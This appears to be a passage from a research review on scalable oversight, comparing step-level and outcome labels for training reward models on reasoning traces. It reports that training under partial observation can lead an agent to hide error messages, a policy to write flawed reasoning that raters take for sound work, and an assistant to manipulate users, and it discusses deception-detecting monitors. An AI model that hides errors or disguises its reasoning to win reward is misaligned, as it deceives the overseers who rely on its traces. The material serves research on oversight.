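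With admissions fixed at 0.4, the 0.92 score for right answers gives the developer one equation:

0.9 × (value if sound) + 0.1 × (value if unsound) = 0.92.

The true values, 1 for sound reasoning and 0.2 for unsound, fit the rater's score, but so do 0.9 and 1.1, which would make unsound reasoning the better kind. The developer could tell these pairs apart by also collecting feedback on harder problems, where the same rater believes that only half of right answers come from sound reasoning. On those problems, the true values predict a score of 0.6 and the false ones a score of 1. This works only if the developer knows how often the rater believes right answers are soundly reasoned in both sets of problems.

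The CUDA example has the same difficulty. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. The NumPy example is unambiguous because the same states also occur in attempts that the rater can identify, and feedback on those attempts determines the missing value.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four simulated cases, with a rater whose beliefs they had specified. The rater saw the same things under both methods, and only the developer's model of the rater differed.

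| Case | Ordinary training | Training that models the rater's limited view |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, h = 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, h = 90% | Makes an open attempt | Stops after the drivers, the best policy |
| NumPy, rater 90% sure that silence means success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly, the best policy |
| NumPy, rater 10% sure that silence means success | Installs with the long report | Installs quietly, the best policy |

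Ordinary training failed in all four cases, and the corrected version succeeded in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because ambiguity remained in that case too. So the theory explains only the two NumPy successes, which occurred in an environment with a few states.

Without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead only to small errors in the learned return. Specifying those beliefs is harder because, as Lang and colleagues concede, nobody forms probabilities over complete histories of a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these histories with features that people do think about, such as whether a piece of code has a security flaw, and suggests using large pretrained models to represent what raters believe about them. Li and colleagues object that developers have to specify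 such beliefs by hand and that the beliefs don't transfer to open-ended tasks.

The correction also requires a reward model that can read the trace. The corrected return depends on what happened, so the model has to see whether the reasoning was sound even if no rater does. Raters can't remove this requirement by choosing differently. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action usually ends in a state that looks the same as the result of a worse action, and occasionally in a third state that looks different. Whatever rule the raters use to choose, training leads to one of the two inferior actions.

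Li and colleagues show the full record to models instead of raters. A monitor reads everything the agent did and reports any deception, a verifier checks the report, and the agent loses reward if the verifier upholds it. In the invented case, an expected penalty above 0.52 would make the unsound answer score less than an admission. They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor and the agent cannot reach an equilibrium in which the agent deceives. The result also holds with an imperfect verifier if the penalty remains large enough and the verifier's average scores are off by less than half the difference between a correct all-clear and a false report. That condition is hard to meet for long reasoning traces because the verifier has to be reliable on whatever the policy has learned to write.

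Lang and colleagues also mention the cheaper option of combining many partial-view judgements with a few expensive full-view ones. In the invented case, a few judgements from raters who could recognise sound and unsound reasoning would be enough to establish the values as 1 and 0.2. The reward model would still need to distinguish the two kinds of trace.

### When the hidden part is reasoning

Hiding the trace causes no error in the reward if only the answer matters and the rater can judge it without the working. If an unsound right answer were also worth 1, every right answer would score 1 whatever the rater believed about the reasoning, and both errors would be zero. Anyone can check x = 14 by substituting it into the fraction, but an estimate or a diagnosis is harder to judge, and the working may be the only practical way to check it. Labels on steps might also help a policy learn faster,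 even when the developer cares only about answers.

A developer who wants sound derivations loses something by hiding the trace, but showing it doesn't guarantee that raters will judge it correctly. Lang and Forré distinguish seeing an attempt from being able to evaluate it. In one of their examples, a rater sees a whole block of code but misses a security flaw. If the rater never notices such flaws, the feedback is compatible with a return function that rewards them. Likewise, someone who reads all of trace B but overlooks its sign errors will score it as if it were trace A. Emmons says he also had this kind of limit in mind when working on partial views, since an AI that searches further ahead in chess effectively sees facts that its opponent can't. He adds that the paper contains no precise result about this limit.

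A developer can partly fix the problem in Lang and Forré's example if the rater also sees another block of code and notices the flaw in it. The developer can then learn how much the rater dislikes flaws and apply that to the block where the rater missed one. For reasoning, this would mean including some traces with obvious errors. The developer would still have to know which errors raters had missed in other traces, and if someone has already found those errors, correcting the labels may be simpler.

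The policy also writes the trace itself, unlike a log that the operating system produces. Lang and colleagues set aside cases where an AI tells the rater what happened, such as a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are gaining value. Their theorem would still apply if the trace counted as part of what happened, but the rater's belief would then have to include how far to trust the trace.

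A trace is both evidence of how the model reached its answer and a product that training can reward. If a developer wants derivations for students, the trace is the product they need, and raters have to see it. A developer who wants to know whether the model took an illegitimate shortcut can use the trace only as evidence, and rewarding a convincing trace weakens that evidence.

Suppose the rater in the invented case now reads every trace, scoring an attempt at 1 if the reasoning looks sound and 0.2 if they find a flaw. Reading the whole trace helps, because sound work gets its full value and plainly unsound work scores less than an admission. But the policy may also learn to write unsound reasoning that looks sound. If the rater misses a share m of these disguised flaws, the flawed attempts score 0.2 + 0.8m on average, and an admission scores higher only if m is below 25%. This is the same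 threshold as before, but it now applies to the rater's error rate instead of the rater's belief. Experiments would need to measure that error rate on traces the policy writes after training, which may be harder to judge than those it wrote at the start.

Even if m is high, the wider view doesn't make unsound answers more attractive than they were at 0.92 unless the rater misses more than 90% of the flaws. But it could make the traces harder to monitor for anyone who reads them later, a risk Korbak and colleagues describe.

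*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies a similar trade-off in economics, using a model of an expert who wants to appear able to an employer. It distinguishes between showing the employer the consequences of the expert's action and showing the action itself. When the employer can see the action, the expert has a reason to ignore useful private information and do what an able expert would be expected to do. The decision is then less likely to be right, and the employer learns less about the expert's ability. This result depends on a condition on the expert's information, so it doesn't imply that seeing actions always hurts. The equivalent for an AI model would be to write the textbook method because raters recognise it, even when a less familiar method was more likely to work.

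A model may leave things out of a trace without trying to mislead the reader. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses an assistant that can limit what a person observes, and finds that it may do so to communicate something only it knows. This also destroys useful information, and in the paper's experiments the assistant's incentive to limit observation grew with the amount of private information it had. Similarly, a trace that omits failed attempts might direct a rater to the steps that matter while concealing that the model tried twelve methods and kept the one that gave a plausible number.

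A trace that raters never see can still lose its value as evidence. Yan and Hewitt's list of possible causes includes developers accidentally using the trace in grading, and one model writing both the trace and the output that earns the reward. In the second case, habits that raters reward in the model's answers could carry over into its reasoning.

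## Theory of how many steps need labels

Unlike in the last section, the rater here sees the whole trace, and only the amount of labelling varies. A developer who labels only whole attempts must work out which steps caused a success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. Step rewards address this directly, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they are harder to collect and easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly.

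### How much a label reveals

Suppose a trace has ten steps, each right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If a rater reports only that the trace contains an error, the probability that any given step is wrong rises from 10% to 15%. It rises equally for all ten, so the developer can't tell which steps are more likely to be wrong.

Information theory measures a label by how much uncertainty it removes on average. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A verdict on one step of this trace carries only 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually yes. The table compares four kinds of label, assuming that a rater who only has to find the first error stops reading there.

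| Label | Bits | Steps read on average | Bits per step read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace right or not | 0.93 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| Right up to step 5? Up to step 10? | 1.55 | 6.5 | 0.24 |
| Position of the first error, if any | 3.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| Every step right or wrong | 4.69 | 10 | 0.47 |

The first three labels take the same amount of reading, so a rater can triple the information by naming the faulty step. Labelling all ten steps gives more information per trace but no more per step read. If reading time is fixed, a developer gets as much information by having raters stop at the first error and move on to another trace. Stopping is probably better in real traces, because the steps after an error usually depend on it.

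If a program can check the answer, nobody has to read the trace to produce the first label, but a program that checks only answers would pass trace B. The label also becomes less useful as traces get longer. With 100 such steps, only about 0.003% of traces are right throughout, and a verdict on the whole trace provides 0.0004 bits of information. A rater looking for the first error still reads only ten steps on average, and finding it provides 4.7 bits.

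These figures describe what one label reveals about one trace. A model can also combine labels from many traces, and theorists have reached different conclusions about how much this makes up for missing step labels.

### When labels on whole attempts are enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies training on a fixed collection of attempts. Each step has a reward, but the developer knows only the total for each attempt. The method estimates step rewards whose totals match the known ones as closely as possible, then uses them in any training method designed for step labels.

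How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how often the collected attempts include what the new policy would do. Each combination of a situation and a step has a ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that step, divided by how often the old policy did. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the old policy gets each step right 90% of the time and the new one always does. If earlier steps don't affect later ones, C is 1/0.9, or 1.11, for a trace of any length. For whole attempts, the ratio is 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.9, for ten steps and about 38,000 for a hundred.

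Outcome labels seem to require the second kind of coverage, since each label belongs to a whole attempt. Jia and colleagues prove that the first kind is enough. Their error in estimating a policy's value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The number of attempts needed therefore grows with H³ × C. In the worst case, training with step labels also needs a number proportional to C, so outcome labels are no harder to learn from "up to polynomial factors in horizon", the horizon being the length. Those factors can be large: H³ is 1,000 for ten steps and a million for a hundred. The formula is an upper limit, though, and the real cost may be lower.

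The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might overrate the first half of an attempt by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3, leaving the total correct. But if many different openings lead to the same midpoint, an error that varied between openings would make some totals wrong. Only errors common to all the openings can go undetected, and those cancel for the new policy too. Jia and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers the estimated value of a policy but not the score of each step, so it is not enough for a developer who wants to show students which line is wrong.

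They also analyse step rewards estimated from continuations. Their advantage function corresponds to the progress label A, the change in V over a step. In the algebra example, V starts at 0.8 and ends at 1. Writing the correct line adds 0.2. Making the sign error and then correcting it changes V by −0.5 and then +0.7, which also totals 0.2. The total is always the outcome minus the starting V, so the policy with the most total progress also has the best outcomes. This holds whichever model writes the continuations, even one that always fails and so gives no feedback before the answer.

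Rewarding V after each step (the Q-function in reinforcement learning) lacks this property. The correct line and the answer x = 14 would earn 1.0 each, totaling 2.0, and adding the harmless remark about the denominator would raise the total to 2.8. Jia and colleagues prove that choosing a policy by this reward can give the wrong one even when the number of steps is fixed. In their example, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the full reward range.

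### How evidence about early steps fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether a particular step was good. The ten-step trace has a 39% chance of being entirely right if its first step is right, and no chance otherwise. For a hundred-step trace, a right first step leaves only about a 0.003% chance, so the trace almost certainly fails either way. A developer would need about 34,000 traces with a right first step to expect one success.

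Errors that the model can repair also weaken the evidence. In Emadi's example, a trace is on track, has a minor error or has a fatal error. At each step, an on-track trace stays on track with probability 0.7, and a trace with a fatal error gets back on track with probability 0.1. After ten steps, a trace that started on track has a 37.8% chance of being on track, and a trace that started with a fatal error has a 37.2% chance.

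Emadi's general result uses a contraction rate η, the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step. If Δ² is the difference just after step t, and ε is the accepted total error rate, then the number of outcomes needed is at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²).

The requirement grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, the furthest a developer with n outcomes can reach back:

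H − t ≤ ln(nΔ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η).

With a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, that is about 110 steps when η = 0.9 and about 32 when η = 0.7. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps when η = 0.9 and two when η = 0.7.

Sampling more attempts at the same problem helps even less, because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. When Emadi had a language model make 16 attempts at each of a set of grade-school problems, the 16 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent attempts. The tests of fading itself used artificial chains built to fit the assumptions, so the value of η for a real reasoning model is still unclear.

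### Why the two papers point different ways

Most of the disagreement comes from how much each step depends on the steps before it. The coverage ratio C is 1.11 if earlier errors don't affect later steps. If an error spoils everything after it, the situation at step 100 includes whether the trace is still free of errors. The old policy gets through all 100 steps without an error only 0.003% of the time and the new one always does, so C rises to about 38,000. This is why Emadi places deep reasoning outside Jia and colleagues' conditions. Their theorem is still true there, but the number of attempts it requires grows exponentially with the length of the trace.

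Jia and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for language models. When a model writes token by token, each situation is the entire text so far, so covering individual steps amounts to covering whole attempts. Their result is more useful where different routes lead to the same situation, as in some robotics tasks. This might also be true of reasoning if all that matters at a given point is which facts the model has established, not how it worded them.

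Jia and colleagues also use a different outcome label from the pass-or-fail verdict in Emadi's model. They observe a total, which in the ten-step example could be the number of right steps. That number carries 1.84 bits, about twice as much as the verdict. But a high total doesn't mean the whole trace is valid. A policy that gets 99% of steps right averages 99 right steps out of 100 but writes a fully valid trace only 37% of the time.

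Finally, Emadi's lower bound applies to tests that use only the outcomes. A model that reads the text might see a bad expansion of brackets clearly cause a failure near the end of one trace, and recognise the same mistake near the start of another. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to read a solution, write out its checks, label each step and then judge the whole, rewarding only the final judgement. After the model was trained on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, its score for finding the first error on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

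Their theory explains only part of that gain. Under the theory, the written checks must contain at least as much information about the steps as they add about the outcome, minus any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. In the ten-step example, this guarantees at most 0.93 of the 3.05 bits needed to locate the first error. The model probably knew enough mathematics already, and the outcome labels taught it to check more carefully. Fan and colleagues expect weaker results where steps don't determine the outcome, and on tasks for AI agents the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

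Other theoretical results also depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the policy collect new attempts as it learns. With good coverage, outcome rewards need only about H times as many attempts as step rewards, where H is the number of steps. But they also construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown numbers. Step rewards solve it with about d² attempts, while outcome rewards need a number exponential in d, so a short trace doesn't guarantee that outcome labels are enough. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) finds a gap between these extremes. Step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that grows like H/ln H, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100, and the reduction is smaller when the labels are noisy.

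### Checking only some points

A developer could skip intermediate checks under Jia and colleagues' conditions, and their paper has no rule for where to place them. Placement matters in Emadi's model because evidence about a step weakens until the next check. If it weakens at a constant rate, even spacing is best, since the hardest step to judge is the first in the longest unchecked stretch.

For the 469-step AIME traces, a horizon of 110 steps would require at least four checks besides the final answer, and a horizon of 32 would require at least 14. In a simulated 20-step chain, evenly spaced checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three uneven schedules. The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the chain's length H, at least as fast as H/log H, to keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially.

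Checks should be closer together where evidence fades faster. Emadi's rule is to put each check as late as possible without letting too much evidence fade before it. In a 50-step example where at most 60% of the evidence survives each of the first 11 steps and 95% survives each later one, one check at step 16 is enough.

These spacing rules assume that a check reveals the state of the solution at that point, so the rater has to judge whether the prefix is valid. Emadi also defines supervision every k steps, in which the rater labels steps k, 2k and so on as valid or invalid. That can be a much weaker check, since a rater who judges only the last inference in trace C will pass it.

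That usually means reading the lines in between, and the rater could then report the first error without reading any more. In the ten-step example, reporting the first error would provide 3.05 bits, compared with 1.55 from two spaced checks. Spaced checks save reading mainly where the rater can test an intermediate result directly, for example by running the code written so far. Emadi's budget formula doesn't capture this difference, because it counts every check equally.

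Labels that stop at the first error also have good theoretical support. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn a verifier from such labels. If one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, about 370 labelled traces are enough to be 99% sure of choosing one that errs on at most 5% of new traces, however long the traces are. For many infinite sets of candidates, the number of labelled traces needed grows only logarithmically with the maximum trace length. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) extends the approach to verifiers that learn as traces arrive, and distinguishes flagging an error too late, which lets a bad step through, from flagging one too early.

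Balcan and colleagues warn that their basic guarantee doesn't hold when a model replaces each rejected step until the verifier accepts the trace. The accepted trace may still be wrong, because the model has searched for something that passes and the new traces may not resemble those in the training data.

Human raters have a similar weakness, which neither Emadi nor Jia and colleagues model. Emadi allows for checks that are wrong at random. A rater who gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, in either direction, preserves at most 64% of the evidence, which at η = 0.9 shortens the allowed gap between checks by about four steps. But a tired rater makes more mistakes late in a long trace, and a policy may learn to write errors that raters find convincing. More checks by the same raters would average out random mistakes but wouldn't correct an error that persuades all of them.

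## Training comparisons of step labels and answer labels

The value of step labels depends on how errors spread through a trace and how well raters find them, so theory can't settle it. DeepMind and OpenAI ran the first large experiments, in 2022 and 2023 respectively. Their models wrote short maths solutions and are now several generations old, but researchers still train reward models on OpenAI's labels.

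### Grade-school word problems

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. Trace B would count as a success on the first measure and a failure on the second.

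They tried two kinds of process supervision. In one, the model imitated step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset. In the other, raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the whole trace, and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one after which the model could not reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". This definition covers both validity and recoverability, so a true statement that led to a dead end would also count.

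Only 21 of 91 candidate raters passed the qualifying test, which required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team also wanted raters to correct the faulty step, but dropped this because it couldn't explain the task precisely enough. After removing unreliable raters and ambiguous problems, the team had labels for 1,560 solutions, or 9,856 steps. Because the dataset was small, the team started the process reward model as a copy of the outcome reward model, then trained it on the step labels.

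For outcome supervision, the model began with five worked examples in its prompt. In each of several rounds, it made 96 attempts at each problem and then trained on the ones that reached the right answer. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the one to submit.

| What the policy trained on | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
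|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Own attempts the outcome reward model liked best | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
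| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions, then steps the process reward model liked best | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Final-answer errors were similar under both kinds of supervision. Uesato and colleagues emphasise the difference in trace error, which was 12.4% for the best model trained by reinforcement on final answers alone and 3.8% for their best process-based method. But the first model started with only five worked examples, while the second had imitated thousands of human solutions. A model that imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7%.

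So most of the gap seems to come from imitating the steps in human solutions. The clearest test of the raters' step labels is the pair of rows where an outcome or a process reward model picked answers from the same policy, trained on human solutions. The trace error was 4.4% with answer labels and 3.5% with step labels, and the ranges overlap almost completely.

The ranges are wide because raters disagreed. Two raters checked about 200 correctly answered problems for each model. The lower figure includes only traces that both raters faulted, while the upper figure includes traces that either rater faulted. The range is roughly 4 to 46 traces for the 12.4% model and 1 to 14 for the 3.8% model.

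Raters named the same first mistake in the training solutions 92% of the time. On the test traces, all of which had right answers, they agreed on 87% of verdicts, but much of that agreement could be chance because most traces were sound. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.34 on the test traces and 0.915 on the training solutions. The team's explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer often contains an obvious mistake, while faults in a solution with a right answer are subtler. In one of the team's printed examples, a rater failed a trace because of a blank line, though the team considered the trace correct.

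The outcome reward model also learned something about whether steps were correct, although its training label for every step was whether the final answer was right. Its predictions matched those labels 77% of the time and the raters' step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally. Part of the difference may arise because the model scores each step from only the text up to that point. Nothing in the first line of trace C reveals that the next line will be wrong, so "correct so far" is an easier label to match than "will end in a wrong answer". But this can't fully explain the difference, which also appeared at the last step, where the model had the whole trace.

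This helps explain the 5.5% row. That policy had no step labels and no human solutions beyond the five examples, but it trained on attempts picked by a reward model that was in effect checking the working. The team warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In maths, a faulty step usually ruins the answer, so answer labels are a fair guide to the steps. But an assistant rated on user satisfaction might score better by manipulating the user, and outcome labels would then reward the bad step.

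Sound reasoning was also useful when only the answers mattered. The team let models decline to answer the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. For a policy trained on human solutions, this cut the final-answer error about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the process reward model. The error fell only about threefold for the policy trained on answers alone. They suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are reliable, but they didn't test this explanation.

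### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human preferences), harder problems (from MATH, a collection of competition questions), and about 80 times as many step labels. They trained reward models but did not use them to train a policy by reinforcement learning, so their results concern choosing among finished solutions.

Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Raters could give a step one of three labels:

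- A neutral step is correct and reasonable in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify.
- A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is negative.

In the algebra problem, 5x = 6x − 14 would be labeled positive, and the remark that x ≠ 7/3 would be labeled neutral. Under these rules, a correct step could be labeled negative if a rater couldn't easily check it. The neutral label let the team decide later how to treat doubtful steps. The choice made little difference, since counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2% on the main test and counting them as bad gave 77.4%.

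Raters had no reference solution, but the team gave them the correct final answer to help them notice their misunderstandings. To qualify, raters had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the team continued to include such questions later to catch raters whose work had declined.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, raters judged several candidates for the next step of an unfinished solution. If all the candidates were bad, raters could write a step themselves. The solution then continued from one of the good steps. The team found this cumbersome. The candidates were often repetitive, and some solutions went on indefinitely with reasonable remarks that made no progress.

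In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and raters stopped at the first negative step. This was partly to make the comparison with outcome supervision fairer. If a solution is correct, step labels and a single label on the whole solution both show that every step is right. If it is incorrect, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the mistake's location. Where answers are hard to check, as in the ten-step example, stopping also keeps the amount of reading similar for both kinds of label.

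For the second phase, the team favored convincing wrong answers, which are solutions that their current process reward model scored highly but that ended in the wrong answer. The model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these, so labeling them was likely to produce useful training data. The team retrained the model and picked new solutions over ten rounds. As a result of this selection, only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of the steps were correct. It also meant that raters would rarely have seen a trace like B, which reaches the right answer through a faulty step.

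For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. Liu and colleagues list the outcome reward model's score as 72.4%, only slightly better than majority voting. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that it rated highly.

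This test had several uncontrolled differences. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 random solutions per problem. That set was more than ten times as large as PRM800K and did not overlap with it. A program labeled the solutions by checking their final answers, so it counted traces like B as correct.

The small-scale experiment removed these differences by applying the three kinds of label described earlier to the same solutions. The large process reward model replaced human raters, and its step labels stopped at the first error. Lightman and colleagues then used the small reward models trained on these labels to choose among 500 solutions. The models trained on step labels performed best at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the large reward model's verdicts on whole solutions came second, and those trained on final-answer checks came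 last.

The gap between the first two results is the best early evidence for step labels, because both sets of labels came from the same judgements, and a solution passed as a whole only if every step passed. The gap between the last two arose because the large reward model could reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The experiment used no human raters, so it doesn't show how human errors would affect the two kinds of label.

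The team used the same setup to measure the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. They trained a selector on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they then labelled, 80% were the most convincing solutions with wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They estimate that this made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Retraining the selector along the way should have helped further, but it made the process unstable for reasons they couldn't identify.

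They also tested the large reward models on exams published after GPT-4's training data had been collected, using 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
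| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The process reward model scored highest on every exam, while the outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. Each exam has few questions, and the exams cover only maths and closely related sciences.

The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their small-scale data, training on a few step labels worked about as well as training on many answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. The advantage of step labels appeared when there were more of them.

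### Later results in maths

Since then, process reward models have usually been better than outcome reward models at choosing among maths solutions, but often by less than in the OpenAI study. In results collected by Liu and colleagues, labels made with *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation method raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.5% on one model's solutions and from 45.3% to 47.0% on another's. Some of the larger gaps they report are less informative because the search method changed along with the labels. For three Gemma models, the outcome reward model picked among finished solutions, while the process reward model guided the search for a solution. Liu and colleagues consider it unsettled whether step rewards help when the policy itself is trained with reinforcement learning.

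A more recent paper, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), trains one reward model on both step labels and answer labels, and lets the answer labels influence the model's scores for earlier steps. To compare the two kinds of label, the researchers removed each in turn. One of their tests was beam search, which uses the reward model to choose which partial solutions to continue.

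| Labels used | Choosing a finished solution | Beam search | Finding the first error (ProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Answer labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |

For choosing a finished solution, answer labels alone did almost as well as both kinds together. Leaving out step labels hurt error-finding most, which the researchers take as evidence that step labels still matter for that task. But step labels alone did only about two points better there than answer labels alone, and both fell well short of the combination, so the two kinds seem to supply different information. Answer labels also did much better in beam search, possibly because they indicate which partial solutions tend to lead to the right answer.

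These results weaken the case that one kind of label is always better. How well answer labels work may also depend on whether the reward model can reason before judging an answer. The model that Fan and colleagues trained on verdicts could write out its checks first, whereas the early outcome reward models produced only a number.

### Outside maths

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared outcome and process reward models across 14 subjects, including law, history and health. They tested each type in two forms. A discriminative reward model reads a solution and outputs a score. A generative one writes a critique, then gives a verdict. Its score is the probability it assigns to a "yes" verdict, averaged over several critiques.

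They began with maths, training all four reward models on PRM800K, and largely reproduced the earlier findings. The discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model. Both generative models did better still, and the outcome version was slightly ahead. The step and answer labels were well matched here because they came from the same human judgements. An answer was labelled positive only if the raters had accepted every step.

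The advantage of step labels disappeared across the 14 subjects. The discriminative outcome and process models did about equally well, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model did best overall. It also beat the other three on a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training. On separate medical and legal questions, it beat the generative process model on solutions from one language model and tied with it on solutions from another.

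However, the step labels came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, not from people as in PRM800K. The model read each solution alongside the correct answer and identified the first bad step. It was instructed to count a step as bad if it was wrong, hard to verify, off-topic or in conflict with the correct answer. The experiment therefore compares answer labels only with machine-made step labels, and step labels from doctors or lawyers might have worked better.

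Lee and colleagues attribute the result partly to label noise. When they randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative process model got much worse. The noise had little effect on the generative one, but its training set contained too few of the long solutions that appeared in the test. To build that set, they had a model write critiques and kept only those whose step verdicts matched the labels. Long solutions require more verdicts to match, so the filter removed many of them. Relaxing the filter let more critiques through but didn't improve the results.

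Length also causes errors more directly. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, and a solution fails when any step is rejected, the model will reject 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 87% of sound hundred-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove a related result: under certain assumptions, a process reward model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error can stay below a fixed limit. Their data only partly fit this result. Across subjects, the generative process model's advantage over majority voting shrank clearly as solutions got longer, with a correlation of −0.61, but for the discriminative process model the correlation was only −0.06.

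Their third explanation is that process reward models reject traces that recover from an error, as Yang and colleagues also found. The process models did especially badly on maths traces with a wrong step but a right answer, which make up about 15% of ProcessBench. But trace B also has a wrong step and a right answer, and it doesn't recover from anything. The test counted a reward model as correct if it accepted such a trace, so some of the process models' "failures" would be correct rejections for a developer who wants valid derivations.

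They recommend a discriminative process model for short traces with clean labels, and a generative outcome model for long traces or mixed subjects. In their tests, the generative outcome model took 0.057 seconds per solution, over a hundred times as long as either discriminative model.

By contrast, *ContextPRM* (2025) reports consistent accuracy gains outside maths. Its step-level reward model learned to judge whether each step coheres with its context, instead of whether it is correct in isolation. If correctness labels transfer poorly from algebra to law, this may be partly because of what they measure. But a coherent argument can still start from a false premise, as the last line of trace C does.

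Paying experts for better step labels would not easily solve the problem, because experts often disagree with each other. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected expert judgements on solutions and arguments in several subjects, mostly written by language models, though they didn't train reward models. For some of these, the experts marked every sentence. For 20% of 2,383 sentences on surgery, two doctors disagreed about whether there was a problem. For 23% of 254 sentences on evidence law, only one of three lawyers objected.

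Answer labels can also be unreliable. Doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each of 319 medical exam questions that the team had chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. On 97 of them, both doctors who answered the question disagreed with the official answer. An automatic check against the official answer would not have revealed this disagreement.

The experts also found it easier to notice that something was wrong than to identify the flaw. In one test, programmers read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. They correctly judged whether an argument was right or wrong 92% of the time, but when an argument was wrong, their account of the flaw matched the reference account only 60% of the time. For arguments that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, the accounts matched only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues caution that some of these cases may be ambiguous, and a language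 model decided whether two accounts matched. Still, the result resembles the low agreement among the GSM8K raters on traces with right answers. Step labels could add most to answer labels on traces like B, but experts also seem least able to label the steps of such traces consistently.

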